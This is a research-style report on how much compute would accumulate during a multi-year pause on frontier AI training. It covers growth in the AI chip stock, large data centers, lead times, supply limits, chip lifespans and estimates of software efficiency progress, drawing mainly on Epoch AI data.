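# How much effective compute builds up during a multi-year pause on frontier AI training

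## What is being estimated

A training pause is a rule or agreement that stops AI training runs above a set size or capability. It may still allow factories to ship chips, data centers to open, and researchers to look for methods that need less computation. If this continues for some years, a developer that resumed training could carry out a much larger run than anyone had before the pause, and more companies and countries could attempt one. An estimate of the build-up therefore needs to cover both how large a run has become possible and how many companies and countries could carry it out.

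### Training runs and why their size matters

A large AI model is a network of adjustable numbers, and a training run sets them. Over weeks or months, thousands of specialized chips pass data through the network and adjust the numbers to improve its output. Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The largest runs exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, counts only the operations that go into the final version of a model, not the experiments that came before. The guide explains that compute matters because models trained with more of it perform better and can do more. Developers have acted on this, and the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*,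 a dashboard updated in November 2026. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete about 70 GPT-4-sized training runs in the 90 to 100 days that OpenAI needed for the original.

The size of a training run is an imperfect guide to capability, though. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thought GPT-5's total development, including experiments, had probably still used more compute, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A pause that stopped only large final training runs would allow such experiments to continue.

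### What accumulates

The compute stock is the total of all AI chips installed at a given time. New capacity is the computing power of the chips delivered in a quarter or a year. Confusing the two leads to large errors, because the stock keeps growing even when deliveries stop growing. For example, if the world has 10 million units installed and receives 5 million a year, the stock reaches 25 million after three years, assuming no chips wear out. A pause that discouraged chip buyers would slow this growth, but the stock would shrink only if old chips were retired faster than new ones arrived.

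Chips used for other work during a pause can still be used for training afterward. Developers use the same hardware to serve customers (inference), train models and run safety research. The simplest option in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, is a temporary pause during which companies must devote all their computing to outside customers. Companies would still earn money from their chips, so they would have a reason to buy more. *How to pace the US frontier* also concedes that companies might stockpile training data for later and that human engineers would keep making models cheaper to run.

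Software progress also accumulates during a pause. It consists of improvements in training methods and data that let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Effective compute is the physical compute of a training run multiplied by the gain from software progress since a chosen base year. If software progress during a pause cut the compute needed for a given capability to a tenth, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP at the end would count as 10²⁸ FLOP of effective compute, with the year the pause began as the base year.

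### The identity

The feasible run is the largest training run that one developer could complete with the chips, time and money within its reach. It is a product of five factors, and a sixth converts it to effective compute:

> feasible run = compute stock × share one developer can gather × FLOP per second per chip × utilization × duration
>
> effective compute = feasible run × gain from software progress

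The usual unit for the stock is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI converts other chips by comparing their peak rate of 8-bit operations with the H100's. A chip three times as fast counts as three units, and the third factor, FLOP per second per chip, stays fixed at the H100's speed. Raising both the stock and FLOP per second per chip for the same hardware improvement would count it twice.

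The share depends on how much of the world's stock a developer controls and how much of that it can spare for one run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, for everything it did. Committing all of it to a single run would have meant turning customers away and halting experiments. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published by the news site Transformer, an Epoch AI researcher said that a 10²⁷ FLOP run would need at least 200,000 chips and would probably have tied up about half of OpenAI's for three months. On those figures, the share for one run is between about 5% and 8% of the world's stock. After a pause, that share could rise if a government pooled the chips of several companies, or fall if a company had spent the pause signing up customers and had fewer chips to spare.

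A chip's speed depends on the precision of its arithmetic. *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, an online reference table, lists the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. No large run sustains its chips' peak rate, because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilization is the fraction of the peak that a run achieves. According to Epoch AI, it is typically 30% to 50% for large runs.

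The length of a training run has a soft limit. Training times for frontier language models have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and longer runs account for roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, because a developer that started later would have better chips and methods and would overtake the run already under way. Training time doesn't accumulate during a pause the way chips do. If anything, the limit would change with the pace of progress, since slower improvement in chips and methods makes long runs more attractive.

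The identity does not account for experience from earlier training runs. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an analysis of how a cap on training might lead to faster progress later, points out that a 10²⁸ FLOP run would go better if the developer had done a 10²⁷ FLOP run a year earlier, though its author does not know how much better. After a five-year pause, a developer would attempt a jump in scale with no intermediate runs to learn from. In that respect, the feasible run is an upper estimate of what the chips would deliver.

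### A worked example and the baseline

A developer with one million H100-equivalents, a measure that combines the number of chips with their speed, could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a training run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. This assumes that each H100-equivalent has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision and that utilization is 40%.

The worked example is seven times as large as the largest training run on public record. In the second half of 2026, Epoch AI still listed that run as Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By the same identity, a run of Grok 4's size would take about 145,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days. The number of companies and countries able to repeat the run grows as more of them acquire that much hardware.

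Changing a single factor moves the result by less than a factor of three either way:

| Change to the example | Feasible run (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 × 10²⁷ | 7 |
| Utilization of 30% | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 5 |
| Utilization of 50% | 4.3 × 10²⁷ | 9 |
| 1.5 million H100-equivalents | 5.2 × 10²⁷ | 10 |
| 8-bit arithmetic throughout | 6.9 × 10²⁷ | 14 |
| Nine months instead of 100 days | 9.3 × 10²⁷ | 19 |

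The row with 1.5 million H100-equivalents roughly matches the capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the largest AI data center in Epoch AI's records. So on paper, a tenfold gap between the feasible run and the largest known run already existed in late 2026, before any pause.

That gap may be smaller than it looks, because it is measured from the largest known training run. Developers often disclose too little for a direct estimate, as Epoch AI found when it compiled its list of the largest models, and someone may well have trained a larger model than Grok 4 without publishing the figure. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year since July 2025, it would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, which is almost exactly what Colossus 2 could do in 100 days. But developers do not always follow the trend, as GPT-5 shows. A pause that began at the end of 2026 would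 therefore start with a gap of anywhere from almost nothing to a factor of ten. This report still uses Grok 4 as the baseline because the size of its training run is on record, but a multiple of Grok 4 can overstate what the pause itself adds.

### Two comparisons

The buildup can be measured by comparing the first run after the pause with either the last run before it or the run that would have taken place on the same date without a pause. The first run after the pause can be larger than the former and smaller than the latter. Suppose that the largest run before a three-year pause has a size of 1, that the feasible run at the end of it has a size of 20, and that developers would have reached 100 by then without the pause. The first run after the pause would then be 20 times as large as the largest run before it, but one-fifth as large as it would have been without the pause.

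AI Impacts describes two simplified models. In the first, an underlying curve of progress keeps rising during the pause and developers catch up with it when they resume, so the jump is as large as it can be and the pause causes no lasting delay. In the second, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so there is no jump and the delay is permanent. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between but does not say where. The identity helps show what determines this. Chips installed during the pause move the outcome toward the first model, while factors that depend on AI progress itself, including revenue from new models, the investment it attracts, and AI tools that speed up research, move it toward the second.

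Both comparisons can be made with the economist Li Gan's model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Gan assumes that a developer's compute doubles every six months whether or not it is training. A developer that starts a year late then has four times the compute it would have started with, and can follow its original research path with one eighth of its chips instead of half. It still reaches every milestone on that path exactly a year late. If it instead put half its chips into research, it would move faster than it originally would have, but it would be doing that research with a weaker model than a developer that had never stopped would have.

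### What "overhang" means

From here on, "overhang" means the first of the two comparisons, the gap between the largest training run feasible when a pause ends and the largest run made before it. The gap is given in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a run 100 times as large is an overhang of two orders of magnitude. AI Impacts uses the term similarly, for how far leading developers could quickly scale up training if allowed to.

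An older use of "overhang" concerns running models rather than training them. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the worry that if the best AIs needed only a small part of the world's hardware, a breakthrough could suddenly release thousands of fast copies. Running a model already takes far less hardware than training it. By one rough estimate on the AI Impacts page, GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train and about eight to run. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) uses the term more loosely, for ingredients already in place before a technology takes off, as office computers and modems were before the World Wide Web. Neither quantity can be worked out from the size of the feasible training run, and both could keep growing during a pause on training.

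### Why the question is live

Proposals to slow AI development gained support within the industry in 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued for slower capability gains. In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off its next large training run by at least six weeks, but he still called a full pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026) replied within a day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calling for a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by many years of slowdown. An earlier draft treaty, *An International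 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), allows for a delay of potentially decades.

The objection that a pause stores up compute matters more the longer the proposed pause. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from the research organization Forethought, raises this objection to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a deal between the United States and China that holds back software while hardware keeps growing. Forethought estimates that total compute in the scenario rises about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and about a hundredfold again by 2040, while more and more companies and countries acquire enough of it to matter. On enforcement, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) argues that as compute grows, a country that secretly broke the agreement would reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other side less time to respond.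 Both arguments take the growth of compute as given. Forethought's first hundredfold rise comes from the scenario's assumption that the stock grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude, or about fivefold, in each of three years.

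## Measured growth in chips, prices and data centers

The compute stock is the best-documented part of the build-up, because chipmakers publish their revenue and satellites can photograph data centers. But nobody counts all AI chips directly. Epoch AI has the most detailed estimate, which it derives from company accounts.

### How Epoch AI counts chips

Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, so the count depends mostly on estimates for one company. Epoch AI starts with the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter for computing products, about $102 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2025. It splits that revenue among chip models, using what Nvidia's managers have told investors, and divides each part by that model's estimated price. The prices are the weakest part of the estimate because Nvidia seldom discloses them. For an H100 sold in 2024, Epoch AI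 used a range of $25,000 to $32,000, based on press and analyst reports.

Nvidia has provided one good check on Epoch AI's chip estimates. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so overall the model was low by nearly 0.9 million H100-equivalents, or about 5% of the world total at the time.

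Estimates for other makers are less certain. Google buys its TPU chips through the chip designer Broadcom, and Epoch AI infers the number of TPUs from Broadcom's revenue and the likely cost of each chip. Its estimates for Amazon rely on one company disclosure, some visible data centers and a few analysts, and its estimates for Huawei rely only on outside analysts. Where Epoch AI gives a 90% range for a chip model in a given quarter, the top is usually about twice the bottom.

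A constant error in price shifts the level of the count but not its growth rate. The choice of unit can affect both, because H100-equivalents leave out memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal for running models. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

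Customs records are separate evidence of where the chips go, which matters mainly for who could use them after a pause. These records have large errors too. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *Data Insights* describes the mismatch as consistent with smuggling.

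### Growth of new capacity

*Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, January 2026) reported the first total from this count, more than 15 million H100-equivalents sold. Epoch AI also estimated that capacity had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. It described this as growth in total computing capacity, but it fitted the trend to quarterly sales, so the figure measures growth in the capacity added each quarter, not in the total stock.

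In October 2026 Epoch AI replaced the single trend with two periods. New capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when the H100 arrived just as ChatGPT set off a rush to buy chips, and has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024. Some evidence suggests a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant. The slowdown could also be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, by the end of July.

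The lower rate, 2.5 times a year, is the better starting point for a pause beginning now. At that rate, new capacity would grow about 98-fold in five years, compared with about 390-fold at 3.3 times a year.

Part of the earlier growth also comes from wider coverage, because the series has no data on Amazon, AMD or Huawei before 2024. Epoch AI considers the effect minimal because these makers had less than 10% of production at the start of that year, but they account for about 25% of new capacity in its quarterly table for the first quarter of 2024. Excluding them lowers growth between mid-2022 and the third quarter of 2025 slightly, from about 3.4 to 3.2 times a year.

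### Growth of the stock

The yearly figures for new capacity and total sales are sums of quarterly estimates. The 2025 row uses Epoch AI's later estimate that 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of that year.

| Year | New capacity (million H100-equivalents) | Growth in new capacity | Total sold by year end (million) | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 | – | 0.3 | – |
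| 2023 | 1.3 | 4.6× | 1.6 | – |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 4.1× | 6.9 | 4.4× |
| 2025 | about 13 | 2.5× | about 20 | 2.9× |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives slightly higher growth for 2025: new capacity of 2.7 times the 2024 figure and a tripling of the stock. Either way, the stock grew faster than new capacity. The reason is simple arithmetic, ignoring retirements:

> growth of the stock = 1 + (new capacity during the year ÷ stock at the start of the year)

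The stock was still small at the start of 2025 because most of the growth was recent. Deliveries of 13 million, added to the existing 6.9 million, multiplied it by 2.9. If deliveries keep growing at a steady rate, the stock's growth approaches that rate. At 2.5 times a year, each year's deliveries settle at 1.5 times the opening stock. If deliveries then stayed flat for a year, the stock would still grow by about 60%.

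The 20 million figure counts chips delivered, some of which are not yet running. Epoch AI put the number in operation at about 16 million if installation takes one quarter and about 12 million if it takes two. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported that the gap between delivery and use was about three months in May 2025 and had fallen to weeks by the end of that year. This lag hardly matters for a pause of several years, since all chips delivered before the pause would be running well before it ended.

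No later world total was available by early December 2026, but the growth rate allows a rough estimate. If makers sold 2.5 times as much new capacity in 2026 as in 2025, or about 33 million H100-equivalents, cumulative sales would reach about 53 million by the end of the year. Growth of between 2 and 3 times would put the total between 46 and 59 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100s. That is more than all makers together sold in the last quarter of 2024.

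In the Plan A scenario, the stock grows fivefold each year from 2030 to 2033. That would be faster than its growth in 2024 or 2025, and it would start from a much larger base.

### More chips, better chips and more spending

New capacity can grow because buyers spend more or because each dollar buys more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance has improved by 49% a year since 2023, after adjusting for inflation. New capacity has grown 2.5-fold a year, which implies that spending has grown by about 68% a year (2.5 / 1.49 ≈ 1.68). That is close to the growth in capital spending by the largest cloud companies, which has been about 70% a year. In orders of magnitude, price-performance contributes 0.17 of the yearly 0.40 and spending contributes 0.23.

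The same growth can also be split into more chips and faster chips. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold about 1.3 times as many chips as a year earlier, excluding a weakened model for China. The average chip was 2.3 times as fast, because Blackwell had largely replaced Hopper, so the computing power sold tripled. Buyers paid about twice as much, since a Blackwell chip costs far more than an H100. Price-performance therefore improved about 1.5 times. A projection that multiplied growth in spending by growth in speed per chip would be much too high, because higher prices per chip offset most of the gain in speed.

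Price-performance improves in steps. It was almost flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as most new spending shifted to Blackwell chips. A one-year pause might therefore bring hardly any improvement or most of a doubling, depending on where it fell between chip generations. The average trend is more reliable over five years. If spending stayed flat and the 49% annual trend continued, compute deliveries in the fifth year would be about seven times the level before the pause. That depends on chipmakers continuing to develop new generations for a market that had stopped growing.

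The balance between spending and price-performance may have shifted recently. Kelly (2026) reported in August, in *‘Now, compute is revenue’*, that Nvidia's data center revenue had risen 117% in a year. Blackwell already made up most of Nvidia's sales at the start of that year, and Rubin had brought in no revenue by its end, so spending probably accounts for more of the latest growth than the long-run split suggests. That would make the growth more sensitive to a pause if the pause frightened off investors.

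### The largest data centers

The compute available for a single training run depends on the size of the largest sites as well as the world total. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of data centers from satellite images and building permits. By September 2026, its database covered 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI compute, according to *AI data centers*. The largest site in the database may therefore not be the largest in the world.

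Since August 2024, the record for computing power at one site has doubled about every seven months, or grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year. xAI's Colossus 1 held the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Sites used by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta later took the lead, and Colossus 2 reached 1.5 million H100-equivalents by November 2026. The record for electrical power has doubled every ten months, or grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year. The ratio implies that computing power per watt rises by a factor of about 1.4 a year, so a site with a fixed power connection can keep adding computing power as its owner replaces old chips.

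In June 2026 Epoch AI listed the capacity it expected at sites under construction:

| Site | Main user | Expected capacity (million H100-equivalents) | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodnight | Google DeepMind | 2.0 | October 2027 |
| Crusoe Abilene Expansion | Microsoft | 1.5 | November 2027 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | Not listed | 3.5 | November 2027 |
| Hyperion | Meta | 3.7 | January 2028 |
| Stargate UAE | OpenAI | 2.0 | January 2028 |
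| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 1.7 | March 2028 |
| Fort Wayne | Google DeepMind | 1.4 | April 2028 |

Together these seven sites would hold about 16 million H100-equivalents, as many as the whole world had running at the end of 2025. The plans still fall short of the trend of doubling every seven months. Continuing that trend from Colossus 2 would give a site of about 6 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, but Hyperion is due to have 3.7 million, which is closer to a doubling every eleven months. Plans can also turn out to be too low. The June list had Colossus 2 at 1.1 million in July, well below what Epoch AI reported in November.

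Data centers of around a gigawatt take about two years to build, so many would already be well under way if a pause began at the end of 2026. Their owners would have to decide whether to finish them. A one-year pause would be too short to plan a new site of this size and bring it into operation.

### Why larger build-outs take longer

Epoch AI has argued that compute growth will slow as projects get bigger, because of lead time, the time between deciding to build computing capacity and having it in use. Nobody knows how much a model trained with a thousand times more compute would earn, and the hardware would cost roughly a thousand times more. Epoch reasons that investors therefore prefer to scale up in steps of perhaps ten times, releasing a product and checking the returns before deciding on the next step.

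Each larger step requires something that takes longer to obtain:

| What the developer needs | Total investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data center | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | About $30 billion | 2 years |
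| A new leading-edge chip factory | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

These figures suggest that lead time grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in scale. Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which in mid-2025 had over $15 billion of compute, growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

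It may seem odd that one year per tenfold increase can cause a five-year delay, when $1 trillion is less than a hundred times $15 billion. The delays add up because every round of investment has to wait for the one before. Growth of 2.2 times is 0.34 orders of magnitude, so each round that used to take a year takes about 0.34 years longer than the last. A rough reconstruction is:

> time needed ≈ n + 0.17n²

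Here *n* is the number of years the growth would have taken at the old rate. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion would have taken 5.3 years, and the extra term adds 4.8. The total is 10.1 years from mid-2025, so the cluster arrives in the second half of 2035.

The result depends heavily on the added year. Epoch AI itself says the added time might be only four months per tenfold increase, which would move the date in the same reconstruction to about 2032. It also notes that lead times can shrink. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, and a government could spend heavily to shorten a project or start on permits before securing funding.

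Events since then have gone against the argument. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, so its growth has sped up from 2.2 times a year instead of slowing. The lead-time analysis dated the Hyperion site to late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects 3.7 million H100-equivalents there by January 2028, though the two dates may refer to different stages of construction.

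However, the slowest steps remain untested. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the chip supply by taking a larger share of it, which does not require new factories. Epoch AI expects them to run out of room to do this within a few years. After that, growing fourfold a year would require the world's AI capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

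During a pause, investors could no longer use the returns on a larger model to judge whether to fund the next expansion. But a long pause would give slow projects time to finish. A chip factory approved at the start of a five-year pause could be producing chips by the end.

### Limits on supply

Shortages already slow the growth of compute. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI attributed mainly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic.

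Electricity is one of the main limits on data center growth. Construction Dive reported figures from the real estate firm CBRE showing that data center capacity under construction in North America fell nearly 6% in the year to late 2025, the first sign of a slowdown in six years. CBRE's research director attributed the drop to limits on power and electrical equipment. Demand was still strong, since only 1.4% of existing space was empty. Uptime Institute's *US capacity growth stumbled in 2025* (2026) puts capacity under construction at 6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, down from 6.4 a year earlier. It also cites the research firm Wood Mackenzie, which found that developers added 25 gigawatts of planned projects in the last quarter of 2025, about half as much as in the quarter before.

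These figures are weaker evidence of a slowdown than they appear. They cover every kind of data center, not only those built for AI. CBRE's 6 gigawatts also covers only the main markets, and several of the largest AI sites are outside those markets, in places like New Carlisle, Indiana. Total supply rose 36% over the same period, so capacity under construction fell partly because builders had finished so much of it.

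A shortage of memory or packaging capacity can hold up the production of AI chips, because each chip needs stacks of fast memory right next to its processor, and packaging is the step that joins them. Construction Dive reported that the PC and server industries had begun to face shortages of memory and storage chips. Newer AI chips add to the demand. Nvidia's B300 has roughly 100 gigabytes more memory than the B200, and Epoch AI estimates that the extra memory adds about $6,000 to its price. If the memory shortage continued through a pause, price-performance would improve more slowly than one would expect from faster processors alone.

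Money may become a limit too. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow or draw on savings to keep up the pace. In a later case study of Anthropic's expansion, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for frontier developers, but that conclusion assumes that lenders expect AI revenue to keep growing.

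Local opposition is harder to measure because it would appear in the chip series only as slower sales, if at all. Residents who object to a data center can delay its permits or drive the project elsewhere. In US permitting, federal environmental reviews averaged about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, although Epoch AI expected them to be less of an obstacle in the political climate of 2025.

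These limits all slow growth but don't reduce the stock already in place. If building continued during a pause, several of them would ease as new power plants and memory factories opened.

### How long chips last

Chips are eventually retired, which matters in a long pause. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an Nvidia AI chip at three to six years but does not subtract retired chips from its totals, because sales have grown so fast that old chips are a small part of the stock. Under the rough estimate for the end of 2026, 62% of all capacity sold by then would be less than a year old.

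That reasoning fails if sales stop growing. Suppose a pause begins at the end of 2026 with 53 million H100-equivalents installed, and that every chip retires exactly at the end of its lifespan. The share of the original stock still working would be:

| End of pause | Three-year lifespan | Six-year lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 87% | 100% |
| After three years | 0% | 97% |
| After five years | 0% | 62% |

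If chips last less than five years, none installed before a five-year pause would still be in service when it ends. The size of the feasible training run would then depend entirely on chips delivered during the pause.

Lifespan also limits the stock's growth when deliveries are flat. Once retirements match deliveries, the stock levels off at yearly deliveries multiplied by lifespan. At 33 million H100-equivalents a year, that is about 100 million with a three-year lifespan and 200 million with a six-year one, or roughly two to four times the stock at the end of 2026. Growth would stop after two years of the pause with the shorter lifespan and continue for all five years with the longer one.

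Chip lifespans during a pause would probably be toward the upper end of the range. Owners often retire working chips because newer ones make better use of the same power and space, and they would have less reason to do this if new chips became scarce. The 2026 market also supports a longer lifespan. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents that xAI had begun installing in 2024, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. But these chips were only about two years old, so the deal is little help in judging how well a chip would hold up after five or six years.

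### Trends measured during a race

All of these trends come from a period when developers were competing to train larger models. In Epoch AI's table, new capacity rose every quarter from early 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, the last with complete data. The series includes no downturn, so it cannot show how far orders would fall if the largest training runs stopped.

A pause could affect each part of the trend differently. Spending depends most directly on the AI race. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and growth like that persuades investors to pay for more chips. Epoch AI warned in May 2026 that there was no guarantee of rapid growth in capital spending after that year, even without a pause. Price-performance might keep improving for longer, because chipmakers work on new generations years in advance, but they fund that work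 through sales to customers who might spend less during a pause. Data centers already under construction are the least uncertain part, though owners could leave finished buildings half empty.

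## Studies of software progress and whether it would continue

Software progress is harder to measure than hardware growth because a better training method shows up only in the models developers build with it. Researchers therefore infer software progress by comparing models of different dates and sizes.

### How researchers measure it

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and its average prediction error, the loss, falls as compute rises. In post-training, developers refine the model with worked examples, human feedback and practice on tasks. To measure software progress, researchers collect models with known release dates and training compute, along with each model's loss or its score on standard tests (benchmarks). They then fit a curve. A simple version is:

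> score = a + b × log₁₀(training compute) + c × years

Ten times more compute adds *b* points, and a year of better methods adds *c* points at the same compute. The compute required for a fixed score therefore falls by a factor of 10^(c/b) each year. If *b* is 10 and *c* is 5, the factor is 10^0.5, or about 3.2.

Other studies estimate progress without the equation. They choose a score, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. When there are few models, the estimate can be far off. Epoch AI's February 2026 review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. Epoch AI discards such results as outliers and uses the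 median of many lines.

### From 3 times to 10 times a year

The best-known early estimate, published in 2024 by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, was that efficiency grew about 3 times a year. They found that the compute required to reach a fixed loss halved about every eight months, for a total gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites this estimate alongside Dario Amodei's guess of about 4 times a year and a study of falling prices that found about 3 times.

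Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put many benchmarks on a single scale, so that models that had taken different tests could be compared. Its main method gave 6 times a year, and its alternatives gave 10 and 20. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability by the length of software tasks that models can complete, and estimated 3.5 times a year. Lifland's *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* gives 2.5 to 3.5 times for fixed tests but 6.3 times as an overall best guess.

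| Estimate | Training covered | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 3.5× | 1.9–37× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 2–50× |
| Scher, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 20× | 2–200× |
| Epoch AI, overall judgment | All training | 10× | 2–50× |

The ranges in the last two rows are 80% intervals, and the others are 95% intervals. Even these ranges do not cover every result. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), draws a line for each capability level and takes a weighted average, using weights its author chose by judgment.

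The studies disagree partly because they count different things. The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, while benchmark scores also reflect post-training, which has improved a great deal. Epoch AI's review cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, gained as much on some benchmarks as they would have from 10 times more compute. Developers publish little about how much compute they use for post-training, so some of the gains attributed to software in benchmark studies may have come partly from unrecorded compute.

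The 2024 estimate also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which Ho now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

Better data may explain more of the gain than better algorithms do. If efficiency improved 10 times a year, it would have risen a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models have broadly similar designs. Epoch AI thinks much of the difference comes from filtered and synthetic data, including data used for distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute.

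Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, and a pause would limit how strong that model could be. More companies and countries could use distillation to match the existing frontier cheaply, but it would add little to what the largest developer could achieve when training resumed. Estimates such as MIRI's, which follow the cheapest model to reach each old capability level, are therefore a better guide to how many companies and countries could catch up than to how far the frontier would jump after the pause.

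### Gains that appear only at large scale

Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing improvements from a small modern language model and measuring how much more compute it then took to reach the same loss. They define the gain as a function *f*(C), where the new method needs compute C ÷ *f*(C) to match the result the old method reaches with C. A method is scale-dependent if *f*(C) changes with C.

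Most improvements raised efficiency by a constant factor of less than 2. The main exception was the switch around 2017 from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. The team also calculated that Chinchilla, a 2022 rule for balancing model size against training data, saves more compute in larger runs.

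At 10²² FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023, the extrapolated gains are 352 times from the Transformer, 3.7 times from the Chinchilla rule and 2.6 times from everything else. Together they multiply to about 3,400 times, or 2.1 times a year since 2012. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, whose gains depend on the size of the training run, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of progress may have brought a gain of just 20 times, or about 1.35 times a year, which is slower than chips improved.

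These results imply that researchers can measure steady software progress even when nobody is inventing anything. If developers kept the same modern Transformer and only enlarged their training runs at the historical rate, its advantage over the LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer would not grow.

A pause would stop this kind of growth by limiting the size of training runs, and a projection should not add it back when training resumes. Only methods and data developed during the pause count as software progress, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP with the methods in use when the pause began has a software gain of exactly 1, no matter how much it would outperform an LSTM run of the same size.

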